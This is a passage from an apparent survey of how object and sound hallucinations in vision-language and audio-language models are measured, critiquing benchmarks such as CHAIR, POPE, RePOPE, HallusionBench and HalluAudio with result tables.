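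Zheng and colleagues dispute that caption length itself causes models to invent objects. They measured an object's position as its place in the caption divided by the caption's length. A randomly chosen invented object came later than a randomly chosen real one about 71% of the time in LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat. In one street scene, the first invented object moved from word 58 to word 32 when they cropped the image, and to word 33 when they described part of it in the prompt. In a follow-up test, they added zero, one or two sentences of description and padded each prompt to four sentences, so that prompt length could not explain the change.

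Zheng and colleagues used only 50 images in the cropping and first prompt tests because they had to relabel the cropped pictures by hand. The results make it unlikely that errors simply accumulate with each word. But if models invent objects after running out of ones they recognise, as Zheng and colleagues think, asking for a longer description would also produce more invented objects, so Wei and colleagues' lines fit both explanations. Either way, anyone comparing two models has to control for length.

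Most studies don't do this. The usual protocol, as *ReWEIGH the Evidence* describes it, takes 500 images from COCO's 2014 validation set, uses the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." and stops generation at 512 tokens. *Focus Matters* (2026) and *MaskCD* (2025) use the same prompt and number of images, while *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) words the prompt slightly differently. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) uses 1,000 images and presents the 512-token limit as a way to reduce differences in length. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5's captions averaged a length of about 100 under the same limit, so the limit rarely cuts anything off and seems unlikely to reduce those differences much.

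Even with 500 images, if the true $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 50%, the measured rate will vary by about 4 points either way from one random sample to another. Testing two methods on the same images reduces the noise, but a difference of a point or two is still weak evidence that one is better.

Recall shows whether a model has lowered its hallucination rate by leaving out objects. Zheng and colleagues report it alongside CHAIR and average caption length (presumably in words). They give results for LLaVA-1.5-7B's ordinary output and for its output with two methods for reducing hallucination, CODE and HalTrapper. CODE contrasts the model's predictions with ones based on its own description of the image. HalTrapper, their own method, predicts which objects the model is likely to hallucinate and lowers their probability.

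| Method | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Recall | F1 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output, most probable word each time | 52.2 | 14.6 | 80.3 | 76.9 | 100.8 |
| CODE, most probable word each time | 50.0 | 13.7 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 88.3 |
| HalTrapper, most probable word each time | 41.6 | 11.9 | 80.1 | 79.4 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary output, random sampling at temperature 1 | 58.6 | 18.8 | 76.4 | 72.0 | 105.2 |

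CODE improves both CHAIR scores slightly, but its captions are also about 12 words shorter and mention fewer of the real objects. At the slope that Wei and colleagues found for LLaVA, shortening alone would lower $\text{CHAIR}_s$ by 3 to 4 points, more than CODE's whole gain of 2.2. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different settings. HalTrapper's gain of 10.6 points is much more convincing because length and recall hardly changed.

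F1 combines precision and recall, but papers calculate it differently. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* defines precision as $1-\text{CHAIR}_i$, which would be 85.4% for LLaVA-1.5's ordinary output in the table. Zheng and colleagues give a precision of 73.7% for the same captions, probably because they count each kind of object once per caption, so repeated mentions of real objects don't raise precision. Under the first definition, F1 would be about 83 instead of 76.9.

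### Missing labels and familiar images

The reference set limits CHAIR's accuracy. COCO's annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables or side tables, which people also call "tables". With only these labels as a reference, CHAIR would count a correct mention of a coffee table as a hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues therefore added the human captions, and found that using either source alone produced higher and less accurate hallucination rates.

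The combined set still misses a side table that no one outlined or mentioned. The dining table was the most frequently hallucinated object in nearly every model that Rohrbach and colleagues tested, and furniture made up 20 to 50% of all hallucinated objects. Models probably invent some tables because people often sit at them, but some of the tables counted as hallucinated may have been in the picture.

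This problem should get worse with longer captions. People who write one sentence about a photograph mention the main objects, whereas a model writing a paragraph may also mention a cup on a distant shelf. If COCO's annotators missed the cup, correctly mentioning it makes the model's score worse. Missing labels could therefore account for part of the rise that Wei and colleagues measured.

*From Pixels to Prompts* describes the common check of calculating CHAIR for human captions as well and treating their score as a measure of label noise. This only works if the captions being scored are left out of the reference set. Otherwise, every object they mention counts as present, and their score is zero.

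Another weakness is that models' training data often includes the test images. Wei and colleagues note that developers typically train on COCO, and they ran the same 12 models on NoCaps, a captioning dataset with a wider range of objects. Every model had a higher hallucination rate on NoCaps at every caption length. At 40 words, Gemini-Pro-Vision's $\text{CHAIR}_i$ was 5.2% on COCO and 15.2% on NoCaps.

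Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to training on COCO. That is plausible, but NoCaps also has different objects and labels, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of familiar images. They also conclude that unfamiliar images make hallucination increase faster with length. $\text{CHAIR}_i$ did increase faster on NoCaps for most models, but it increased more slowly for mPLUG-Owl and InternLM-XComposer.

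*ReWEIGH the Evidence* tunes its method on COCO's 2014 training images and tests it on separate validation images. This prevents the method from being fitted to the test images, but the underlying model may already have been trained on them. In 2017, COCO's organisers moved most of the 2014 validation images into the training set, so the later training set includes most of the images usually used for testing.

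### Wider vocabularies and model judges

*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) points out that CHAIR needs a predefined list of objects. The simplest way to relax this limit is to label more objects. AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images, has labels beyond COCO's 80 categories. It also includes questions about attributes and relations, and scoring the answers doesn't require a language model. But annotators still have to decide which objects to list. If a caption mentions a lamp that they overlooked, AMBER would count it as a hallucination, while CHAIR would ignore it because COCO has no lamp category.

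In 2024 Petryk, Chan and colleagues introduced ALOHa, which uses a language model to extract every visible object that a caption mentions. It then matches these objects by similarity of meaning with ones from reference captions and an object detector. ALOHa found 13.6% more of the hallucinated objects than CHAIR did on a set of COCO captions that people had checked, and 30.8% more on NoCaps. The gain was probably larger on NoCaps because many of its objects are outside CHAIR's vocabulary. But ALOHa depends on similarity scores, which may make a dog a fairly good match for a cat, and on an object detector, which can detect things that aren't there.

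Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues developed OpenCHAIR, which uses generated images instead of COCO's photographs. A language model writes captions that mention a wide variety of objects, and an image generator makes a picture from each one. When a multimodal model describes the picture, another language model compares each object it mentions with the original caption. Ben-Kish and colleagues found the benchmark more diverse and more accurate than CHAIR. Because the pictures are new, models are also less likely to have seen them before. However, the image generator may leave out something in the caption or add something that isn't there. If it adds a lamp, a model that correctly mentions the lamp may lose points.

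Kaul, Li and colleagues introduced THRONE in 2024 to handle descriptions that mention an object without claiming it is present. Language models read a free-form description and answer whether it implies that a given object is in the image, so a sentence saying there is no dog should not count as a hallucination. The researchers found that reducing errors on direct questions about objects did not reliably reduce hallucinations in free-form descriptions, and that the two error rates often moved in opposite directions. THRONE still takes its list of objects from existing labelled datasets, and the language models that judge the descriptions can misread them.

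Zheng and colleagues ran a similar check using the objects from POPE, which normally tests a model with yes/no questions about an image. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether LLaVA-1.5's caption mentioned each object. When the absent objects were chosen at random, 97.5% of the objects GPT-4o-mini found in the captions were in the images. This fell to 86.8% when the absent objects were ones that usually appear alongside what the image shows. A model's associations between objects therefore affect its captions even when no question has suggested the object.

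None of these object checks would catch a caption that puts a cat under the sofa when the photograph shows it on the sofa. *Unified Triplet-Level Hallucination Evaluation* (2024) breaks a response into triplets of an object, a relation and another object, such as "cat, under, sofa", and checks each one. It reports that models make relation errors even more often than object errors. This kind of check can make mistakes both in extracting a triplet and in judging it. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real difficulty, since their measure based on single claims agreed with people less often than their simpler matching rule did.

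A model that can see the image could in principle score captions without object labels. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to score descriptions of 50 COCO images from 1 to 10 for accuracy, detail and fluency. LLaVA-1.5's ordinary captions averaged 6.06 for accuracy. Captions produced with HalTrapper averaged 6.12, and those produced with PAI, a method that increases attention to the image, averaged 6.15. With only 50 images, these differences are too small to rank the methods.

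Zheng and colleagues say that PAI repeats content and that this inflated its scores for accuracy and detail. Repetition is a reasonable concern, but their figures don't support the claim about detail. PAI scored 5.47 for detail, the lowest of the three, compared with 6.18 for the ordinary captions. A judge model can also share the biases of the model it judges. If both associate kitchens with microwaves, for example, the judge might mark an invented microwave as correct when COCO's labels would have exposed the error.

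*From Pixels to Prompts* notes that no single measure of faithfulness has become standard. CHAIR remains common partly because it takes few resources to run and its results are repeatable. Another reason is that it labels each object in a caption as hallucinated or not, and *MetaToken* (2024) uses these labels to train a hallucination detector.

### Scores for newer models

Zheng and colleagues chose AMBER for the two newest models they tested, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, because its labels are better than COCO's. They gave the models the prompt "Please help me describe the image in detail." and used random sampling at a temperature of 1, with a limit of 512 tokens. All figures are percentages. Coverage is the share of labelled objects that the description mentions.

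| Model | Hallucinated share of objects | Coverage | Descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11.2 | 50.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.6 | 71.8 | 50.3 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 6.3 | 65.6 | 37.5 |

Qwen2-VL's error rate per object is just over half of LLaVA-1.5's, but slightly more of its descriptions contain an error, probably because it mentions more objects. If errors were independent, these rates would imply about five or six objects per description for LLaVA-1.5 and about ten for Qwen2-VL. The results don't include caption lengths, so we can't tell how the two would compare at the same length. Janus-Pro, from January 2025, improves on LLaVA-1.5 in all three columns, and more recent models may do better still.

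Methods that reduce hallucination in an older model can increase it in a newer one. On AMBER, CODE and two similar methods, VCD and ICD, lowered LLaVA-1.5's per-object rate from 11.2% to 9.0% or less, but they raised Qwen2-VL's rate from 6.6% to between 7.3% and 8.2%. HalTrapper lowered Qwen2-VL's rate to 5.6%, with a slight loss of coverage.

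## Scoring answers to questions about images

Questions, unlike caption requests, let the researcher choose what the model must address, and a short answer is easy to compare with a human one. But a short answer reveals little about how the model produced it. If the cat in a photograph is grey, a model can answer "What colour is the cat?" correctly by using the photograph or by guessing a common colour for cats.

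### Paired images in VQAv2

VQAv2 builds on the dataset from *VQA* (2015), for which Agrawal, Lu and colleagues asked people to write questions about COCO photographs. The questions were meant to stump a "smart robot" but be easy for anyone looking at the picture to answer. The dataset has three questions per photograph and ten human answers per question.

The answers to many of these questions were easy to guess. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. One reason is that people looked at the photograph while writing their questions, so they seldom asked about a clock tower unless the photograph showed one.

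Goyal and colleagues built VQAv2 to make guessing less successful. For each question, they showed a worker the 24 photographs most similar to the original and asked them to pick one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. For "Is the cat asleep?", the worker would look for a photograph of a cat that is awake. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph. The full dataset has about 1.1 million image-question pairs.

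A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both photographs, so it gets at least one wrong whenever the correct answers differ. Goyal and colleagues tested a model that received only the question. It scored 48.2% on the old dataset and 41.4% on the new one, which rose to 43.0% after retraining on the new data. The best model with access to the images scored 59.1% after the same retraining, only about 16 points higher.

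The text-only score is high partly because the pairing is incomplete. Workers found no suitable second photograph for 22% of the original questions. For about 9% of questions, the most common answer was the same for both photographs. By a rough calculation from these figures, a perfect guesser could match the most common human answer about 60% of the time without seeing any image.

Some of the missing pairs would best expose habits learned from text. Workers had trouble finding a photograph where the answer to "What color is the banana?" wasn't "yellow", so a model that always answers "yellow" loses few points on such questions. The workers also had to choose photographs in which the question's assumptions held. They would not have paired "What color is the dog's collar?" with a photograph that has no dog, so VQAv2 doesn't test questions with false premises, which caused many errors in Khayatan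 and colleagues' study.

### From ten answers to one score

The basic rule gives full marks to any answer that at least three people gave. If $n$ annotators gave the model's answer, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\, 1\right)$$

The official program applies this rule to each of the ten possible sets of nine annotators and averages the results. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, this keeps the scores for models consistent with those for people.

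Suppose the question is "What is the cat lying on?" Seven annotators answer "couch", two answer "sofa" and one answers "blanket". The model answers "sofa". In eight of the ten sets, the missing annotator is someone who didn't say "sofa", so both matching answers remain and the score is 2/3. In the other two sets only one matching answer remains, and the score is 1/3. The average is

$$\frac{8 \times \frac{2}{3} + 2 \times \frac{1}{3}}{10} = 0.6$$

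By the same calculation, an answer scores 0.3 if one annotator gave it, 0.9 if three did, and 1 if four or more did. "Couch" would score 1 and "blanket" 0.3.

Before comparing answers, the program puts them in lower case, removes articles and turns number words into digits. It doesn't match synonyms, so "sofa" scores 0.4 points lower than "couch" here. "The cat is lying on a couch" would score zero because no annotator wrote that exact sentence. Agrawal and colleagues chose exact matching because automatic similarity measures often group words that need to be kept apart, such as "left" and "right".

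### Wrong answers and lucky guesses

Even people score well below 100% under this rule. On the original VQA test they scored 83.3% overall and 95.8% on yes/no questions, but only 21.5% on questions beginning with "why". That low score doesn't mean they were hallucinating, because a question like "Why is the cat on the sofa?" has several reasonable answers, and people word each of them differently. Other questions can't be answered from the picture, such as one in the dataset that asks whether a person has 20/20 vision.

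Counting errors are harder to classify. If a photograph shows three cats and the model answers "2", the answer contradicts the image, and Bai and colleagues would count it as an attribute hallucination. But the model may have missed a cat behind a cushion, which is more like a perception error than an invention. VQAv2 accuracy doesn't distinguish between a miscount, a correct synonym that few annotators gave, and a dog that isn't in the image.

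A right answer can also come from guesswork. People who saw only the questions in the original dataset, not the images, scored 40.8% overall and 67.6% on yes/no questions. A model that calls every banana yellow without using the image will usually be right, and its guessing can be detected only with bananas of other colors.

VQAv2 accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for a hallucination rate. Researchers often test hallucination detectors on questions of this kind too, and the same problem arises because a wrong answer is a convenient but imperfect label for a hallucination. *HALP* (2026), for instance, draws 10,000 samples from six visual question answering benchmarks.

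### Yes/no questions about objects

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, avoided most of these problems by asking only one kind of question: "Is there a [object] in the image?" If the labels are right, every wrong "yes" is an object hallucination, and synonyms don't matter. Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses 500 COCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects in the photograph and three about absent ones. They choose the absent objects in three ways, shown here with possible examples for the cat photograph:

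- Random: any of COCO's object types that are missing from the photograph, such as a surfboard.
- Popular: the missing objects that are most common in the whole dataset, such as a person or a car.
- Adversarial: the missing objects that most often appear alongside what the photograph does show, such as a television near a sofa.

Each version has 3,000 questions, and all three use the same 1,500 questions about objects that are present. Besides accuracy, Li and colleagues report precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall, the share of present objects that the model confirms. Their main score is F1. With $TP$ for correct "yes" answers, $FP$ for wrong "yes" answers and $FN$ for wrong "no" answers,

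$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

A model that answers "yes" every time gets all 1,500 present objects right and all 1,500 absent ones wrong. Its accuracy and precision are 50%, its recall is 100%, and its F1 is $3000/4500$, or about 67%. An F1 of 67% can sound respectable, but a model can get it without looking at a single picture. Several early models did little better, as these percentages from the adversarial version show:

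| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 74.4 | 67.7 | 93.3 | 78.5 | 69.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 66.6 | 62.5 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 66.7 |
| LLaVA | 50.8 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 67.0 | 99.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 50.7 | 50.3 | 99.3 | 66.8 | 98.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 |

InstructBLIP was much more accurate on the random version, at 88.7%, so it was far more likely to wrongly identify an absent object as present when the object was plausible than when it was arbitrary.

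F1 is an odd choice of main score for a hallucination test because the formula leaves out correct "no" answers. Two models that each make 300 errors on 3,000 questions, half of them about objects in the image, have the same 90% accuracy. If the first model's errors are all "yes" answers about absent objects and the second's are all "no" answers about present ones, their F1 scores are 90.9% and 88.9%, so the model that hallucinates scores higher. Counting wrong "yes" answers is a more direct measure of how often a model invents objects.

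Li and colleagues argue that POPE's scores depend less on the wording of the prompt than CHAIR's do. They worded the questions for LLaVA in four ways, and its F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%. This is weak evidence, because LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly everything, and a model that always answers "yes" scores 66.7% whatever the wording. A model with more balanced answers would have been a better test.

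They also checked whether the answers agree with the models' captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445, and only five appeared. This shows that a model rarely mentions an object it has denied, but not that a model that wrongly answers "yes" about an absent object will also mention it in a caption. Kaul and colleagues found that errors on questions and in captions often move in opposite directions, which is a good reason not to treat one as a measure of the other.

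POPE and ordinary question-answering tests can also rank models differently. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require background knowledge, LLaVA scored 50.5% and MiniGPT-4 38.7%. On POPE's object questions about images from the same dataset, LLaVA's F1 was 66.6%, no better than always saying "yes", while MiniGPT-4's was 72.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that LLaVA answers questions better because its training included complex ones, whereas MiniGPT-4's instruction data came only from captions.

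*Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes an extended version of POPE with 27,000 questions about photographs from three datasets, COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE and adds 9,000 similar questions about images from Pascal VOC, an older collection with 20 kinds of object. The added questions ask about three absent objects for every present one, so always answering "yes" would give an accuracy of 25% and an F1 of 40%, while always answering "no" would give an accuracy of 75%. Scores from tests with different mixes of questions are therefore not comparable.

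Training on similar questions can also raise a model's score. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model on about 160,000 question-answer pairs in POPE's format, made from COCO images, before testing it on POPE. Some of the gain from such training may come from learning the format and the habits of COCO's annotators. In a fairer test, the study trained a model on other data and tested it directly on POPE, and the paper's method still improved accuracy.

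### Correcting POPE's labels

POPE takes its answers from COCO's labels. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-examine all 500 photographs and agree on a label of "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question. Of the questions POPE labels "yes", 9.3% were mislabeled and another 13.8% were ambiguous. The errors included a scooter labeled "motorcycle" and parsley labeled "broccoli". Of the "no" questions, only 1.7% were mislabeled and 4.3% were ambiguous, mostly because COCO's annotators had missed something small, such as a person behind glass. Whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear" is one of the ambiguous cases.

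These errors favour models that say "yes" too readily. If COCO labels a scooter as a motorcycle, a model that answers "yes" when asked whether there is a motorcycle gets a point, and a more careful model that answers "no" does not. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models. The table shows six of them, with scores averaged over the three versions of the test. The last column is the share of absent objects that the model said were present, under the corrected labels.

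| Model | F1 on POPE | Rank | F1 on RePOPE | Rank | Absent objects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 | 1 | 91.3 | 10 | 13.9 |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9 | 3 | 94.2 | 1 | 5.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7 | 4 | 91.1 | 12 | 13.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 89.3 | 7 | 89.8 | 16 | 13.7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7 | 12 | 94.1 | 2 | 3.9 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4 | 14 | 92.9 | 4 | 2.9 |

With POPE's original labels, InternVL2.5-78B appeared to miss 254 objects that were present. With the corrected labels, it missed about 78, so most of its apparent misses came from wrong or debatable labels. InternVL2.5-26B, which ranked first before the corrections, answers "yes" about absent objects more than three times as often as InternVL2.5-78B.

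The rankings could move this far partly because the scores were so close. All 17 models scored within 4.4 points of each other on POPE, and with 3,000 questions per version, chance can shift a score by about a point. The corrected labels spread the scores out a little more, but the top three models are still within 0.1 points of each other.

On the random version, correcting the labels nearly doubled the number of wrong "yes" answers for most models. InternVL2.5-26B's count, for example, rose from 60 to 111. Bad labels had therefore hidden about half of the apparent object hallucinations in this version, and Neuhaus and Hein suggest that its questions about absent objects have become too easy to be useful. They add that many models are now more than 90% accurate on both present and absent objects, so better labels alone won't make POPE hard again. They recommend supplementing it with DASH-B,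 a similarly designed test with harder questions about absent objects.

### Edited images

VQAv2 has pairs of images but scores each image separately, so a model can earn half the points on a pair by giving the same answer twice. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *HallusionBench*, also score whole groups. A question earns a point only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the image:

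$$\text{question-pair accuracy} = \frac{\text{questions answered correctly for every version}}{\text{all questions}}$$

HallusionBench has 1,129 yes/no questions and 346 images, 181 of them edited by people. Some questions make sense only with an image, such as whether two circles in an optical illusion are the same size. For these, HallusionBench pairs the original illusion with an edited version that has a different answer. Other questions can be answered from memory, such as whether one US state is farther north than another. For these, it compares the model's answer without an image to its answer with a map or chart, sometimes an edited one. In one example, Delaware and Arizona were swapped on a map, and GPT-4V still gave the answer that is true of the real United States.

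GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of 2023, answered 67.6% of individual items correctly but only 31.4% of questions correctly across all versions. LLaVA-1.5 got 47.1% and 9.5%. Random answers would score 46.0% and 15.6%, so LLaVA-1.5 was slightly better than chance on single items and clearly worse across versions. A model that answers "yes" too often would be expected to show this pattern, because the same "yes" can't be right for two versions with opposite answers. These models are now several generations old, and their scores are useful mainly for showing that single-image accuracy can miss such failures.

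Guan and colleagues also use the pairs to infer why a model failed. If the model is right about the original image but gives the same answer for the edited one, they call the error a language hallucination, because they assume the model relied on memory. If the model is wrong about the original, they usually call the error a visual illusion, meaning that it misread the picture. By this method, 22% of GPT-4V's failures were language hallucinations, 46% were visual illusions, and the rest were mixed or uncertain.

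The first inference is shaky because a model could also repeat its answer if it failed to detect a small edit, which would be a vision problem. Veikherman and colleagues look for the evidence in the model's hidden states, which is a more direct way to separate the two causes but requires access to the model's internals.

### Tests that rewrite themselves

Developers can train on any fixed set of questions, deliberately or by accident. Zhou and colleagues therefore included in their UniHall benchmark a program that automatically alters the 2,170 image-question pairs. They borrowed the idea from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it large numbers of modified inputs. The program can pad a question with irrelevant text, complicate its grammar or cite a false authority. It can also add distractions to the background of an image, or show several images and tell the model to use only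 one. A search procedure, in some runs trained by reinforcement learning, looks for the combinations of changes that cause the most hallucinations.

The alterations raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hallucination rate from 29.8% to 36.5% and GPT-5.2's from 28.2% to 34.2%. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered that an image contained no car, but after the program changed the image's style and the prompt's wording, it answered that there was one.

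These increases show that the models are sensitive to such changes, but they aren't estimates of how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use, because the program searches for inputs that make them fail. The altered prompts are also about 17 times longer on average, so part of the increase may come from models losing track of the question. An automatic change to an image can also alter the right answer, for example if a strong change of style makes a vague shape look like a car.

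The unaltered questions give the newest comparison of major models here, although OpenAI and Google have since released successors to the ones below. The figures are percentages of hallucinated answers:

| Model | Yes/no questions | Open-ended questions | Object existence | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 16.0 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 32.1 | 14.5 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.9 | 40.6 | 21.5 | 32.0 |
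| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.0 | 40.2 | 22.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.4 | 39.3 | 14.0 | 32.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B (Vicuna) | 21.3 | 62.1 | 23.0 | 45.2 |

On yes/no questions, GPT-5.2 does no better than LLaVA-1.6, a far older and smaller model, though its hallucination rate on open-ended questions is about half of LLaVA-1.6's. This is probably because many of the 900 yes/no questions are either easy for every model or have labels that no model agrees with, as with the scooter in POPE. Whatever the reason, the yes/no half of this benchmark no longer separates strong models from weak ones, and the random version of POPE has much the same problem.

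The models still score differently on the open-ended questions, but the scoring rule affects the gap between GPT and Gemini. Gemini's longer answers give an automatic check more chances to match one of the listed wrong answers. When Zhou and colleagues scored individual claims instead, Gemini didn't appear substantially more prone to hallucination than GPT.

They also argue that training for stronger reasoning can weaken a model's use of the image, citing a higher hallucination rate in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-5. The difference is 1.7 points, or about 37 answers out of 2,170, which could easily be chance. Their results for InternVL3.5, an open model with published versions from successive stages of training, are more informative. The 14-billion-parameter model agreed with false premises in 24.5% of cases after pretraining and 39.0% after the final round of reinforcement learning. For the 38-billion-parameter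 model, the rate rose from 26.5% to 33.5%. For the 30-billion-parameter model, it rose from 12.5% to 22.0%, but nearly all of that increase came from ordinary instruction training, before any reinforcement learning.

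## Hallucination in audio-language models

Audio-language models, which take sound as input and answer in text, also describe things that aren't there. Suppose someone gives such a model a ten-second recording in which a cat purrs, and then a doorbell rings twice while a man talks in another room. The model could hallucinate in several ways:

- It could add an event, such as a dog barking.
- It could name the wrong source, such as a small engine instead of the cat.
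- It could get the order or the count wrong, for example by putting the doorbell before the purring or reporting three rings.
- It could invent speech, either by quoting words the man never said or by transcribing words from a recording of pure noise.
- If the recording comes from a video, it could infer a sound from the picture, such as piano music because a piano is in view.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HalluAudio*, define a hallucination as any claim that the acoustic evidence doesn't support, which is similar to Yang and colleagues' rule for images, video and sound. Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026), in *MISHAP-Bench*, also include unsupported claims about related facts, such as an award that a song never won. They call these "knowledge hallucinations" and call unsupported claims about the recording itself "context hallucinations".

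### Why the truth is harder to establish

Someone who doubts a COCO label can look at the photograph again and see the object's outline, but a sound label is harder to check. Sounds that happen at the same time mix into one signal, so a man's voice could cover a cat's faint purr, and two annotators could disagree about whether the cat is still purring. Listeners also can't see the source, so they may be sure there is a low rumble but unable to tell whether it comes from a cat or a distant engine.

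AudioCaps (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2019) is the usual reference dataset for everyday sounds. Its clips come from AudioSet, a collection of about 1.8 million ten-second YouTube clips with human labels for 527 kinds of sound. Kim, Kim and colleagues dropped rare labels and all 151 music labels, because most people have trouble telling similar instruments apart, such as a guitar and a banjo. They also dropped labels that require seeing the video or being an expert, such as "inside small room" and "power windows", which left 75 labels.

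Crowdworkers then wrote the captions. They heard each clip and saw its AudioSet labels as hints, and could watch the video as a last resort. Their instructions were to be literal, leave out anything they could see but not hear, and ignore the meaning of any speech. The first release had about 46,000 captions for 40,000 clips, with five captions for each test clip.

The captions average nine words and a clip has about four AudioSet labels, so a caption can easily leave out a background sound. Captions also leave out what people say. If the man in the example says he is expecting a parcel, a model that reports this correctly adds something no reference caption should contain. The labels don't fill all the gaps, since some are wrong or missing, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. *Text-to-Audio Grounding* adds that nothing links a clip's labels to its captions, so it may be unclear whether a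 label and a phrase describe the same sound.

AudioCaps doesn't record when each sound starts and stops, which makes claims about the order of sounds harder to check. *Text-to-Audio Grounding* (2021) added these times for about 5,000 of the clips.

A true detail can therefore look invented. AudioCaps describes one test clip as "A man talking as water splashes". *Sound-VECaps* (2024) pairs this with a fuller caption that draws on visual information and mentions waves crashing on a shore. If a model wrote "waves", it would be right, but a program looking for that word in the AudioCaps caption would count it as a hallucination. The fuller caption isn't a safe reference either, because it also mentions people with cameras, a detail nobody could hear.

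Human captions of the same clip differ a lot too. When Kim and colleagues scored one human caption against the other four, the average was only 21.6 out of 100 on SPICE, a measure of overlap in objects, attributes and relations. The AudioCaps test set has also shrunk as videos have disappeared from YouTube. Only 912 of the 975 test clips were available for *Killing two birds with one stone* (2023), so two studies that use AudioCaps may not be testing on the same recordings.

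### Captions and questions in the same models

Kuan, Huang and Lee (2024), in *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions*, were the first to measure object hallucination in audio-language models. They adapted POPE's yes/no questions to AudioCaps, asking, for example, "Is there a sound of a dog in the audio?" They used each clip's labels to decide which sounds were present, and chose the absent ones in the same three ways as POPE. The "plausible" sounds in the table below are the adversarial ones.

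They also asked the same models to describe the clips, and scored the captions with ECHO, a version of CHAIR for sound. A program extracts the nouns from a caption and counts those that appear in neither the human captions nor the labels. As a check, GPT-4 compared the captions with the same references. The table shows the results, in percentages, when the models always chose the most probable next word. The last row is for a specialised captioning model, where ChatGPT answered the questions using the model's captions and a speech transcript.

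| Model | Random absent sounds accepted | Plausible absent sounds accepted | Caption objects invented, by word matching | Caption objects invented, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 69.5 | 88.2 | 27.8 | 20.4 |
| SALMONN-7B | 86.6 | 78.7 | 33.1 | 21.9 |
| SALMONN-13B | 63.4 | 78.7 | 43.8 | 22.4 |
| LTU-AS | 56.1 | 59.4 | 91.9 | 81.5 |
| Captioning model with ChatGPT | 2.4 | 20.4 | 27.4 | 24.5 |

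Ranking the models by their captions alone, or by their answers alone, would be misleading. Qwen-Audio-Chat's captions were about as accurate as the specialised model's, yet it answered "yes" to 88% of the questions about sounds that were plausible but absent. Of the four audio-language models, LTU-AS answered "yes" to the fewest questions about absent sounds, but it wrote by far the worst captions. Its accuracy on the questions was about 50%, so it was probably guessing.

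Kuan and colleagues conclude that the models understand the sound but not the question. In their tests, adding "Carefully consider the question before providing your answer" raised F1 by 13 to 28 points for three of the models but lowered it for LTU-AS. This is weaker evidence than it seems because they calculate F1 for "no" answers, so a prompt can raise it just by making a model say "no" more often. A model that always said "no" would score 67%, higher than any of the four audio-language models scored without the added instruction.

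Another explanation is that a caption, unlike a question, lets the model choose which sounds to mention. Captions from the three better models mentioned only about 12 to 15% of the reference objects, so they left out most of the objects they could have got wrong.

The reference data also affects both tests. Word matching counted almost twice as many invented objects in SALMONN-13B's captions as GPT-4 did, which suggests that many of them were synonyms or reasonable paraphrases. In the yes/no test, sounds that often accompany the labeled ones are also the most likely to be in the clip without a label, so some "yes" answers about them may be marked wrong when they are correct.

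### Newer models

HalluAudio has 5,720 questions about speech, music and other sounds, which three researchers checked by hand. These are percentages of correct answers for six of the models on four kinds of question about everyday sounds:

| Model | Is a labelled sound present? | Is a random sound present? | Does one sound come before another? | Do two sounds overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 88.0 | 98.2 | 88.9 | 88.0 |
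| MiMo-Audio | 71.5 | 95.3 | 91.0 | 94.9 |
| Step-Audio-2 | 99.2 | 62.7 | 92.7 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 95.4 | 39.8 | 85.5 | 66.5 |
| Kimi-Audio | 93.6 | 6.4 | 39.3 | 28.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 10.1 | 78.2 | 28.0 | 25.5 |

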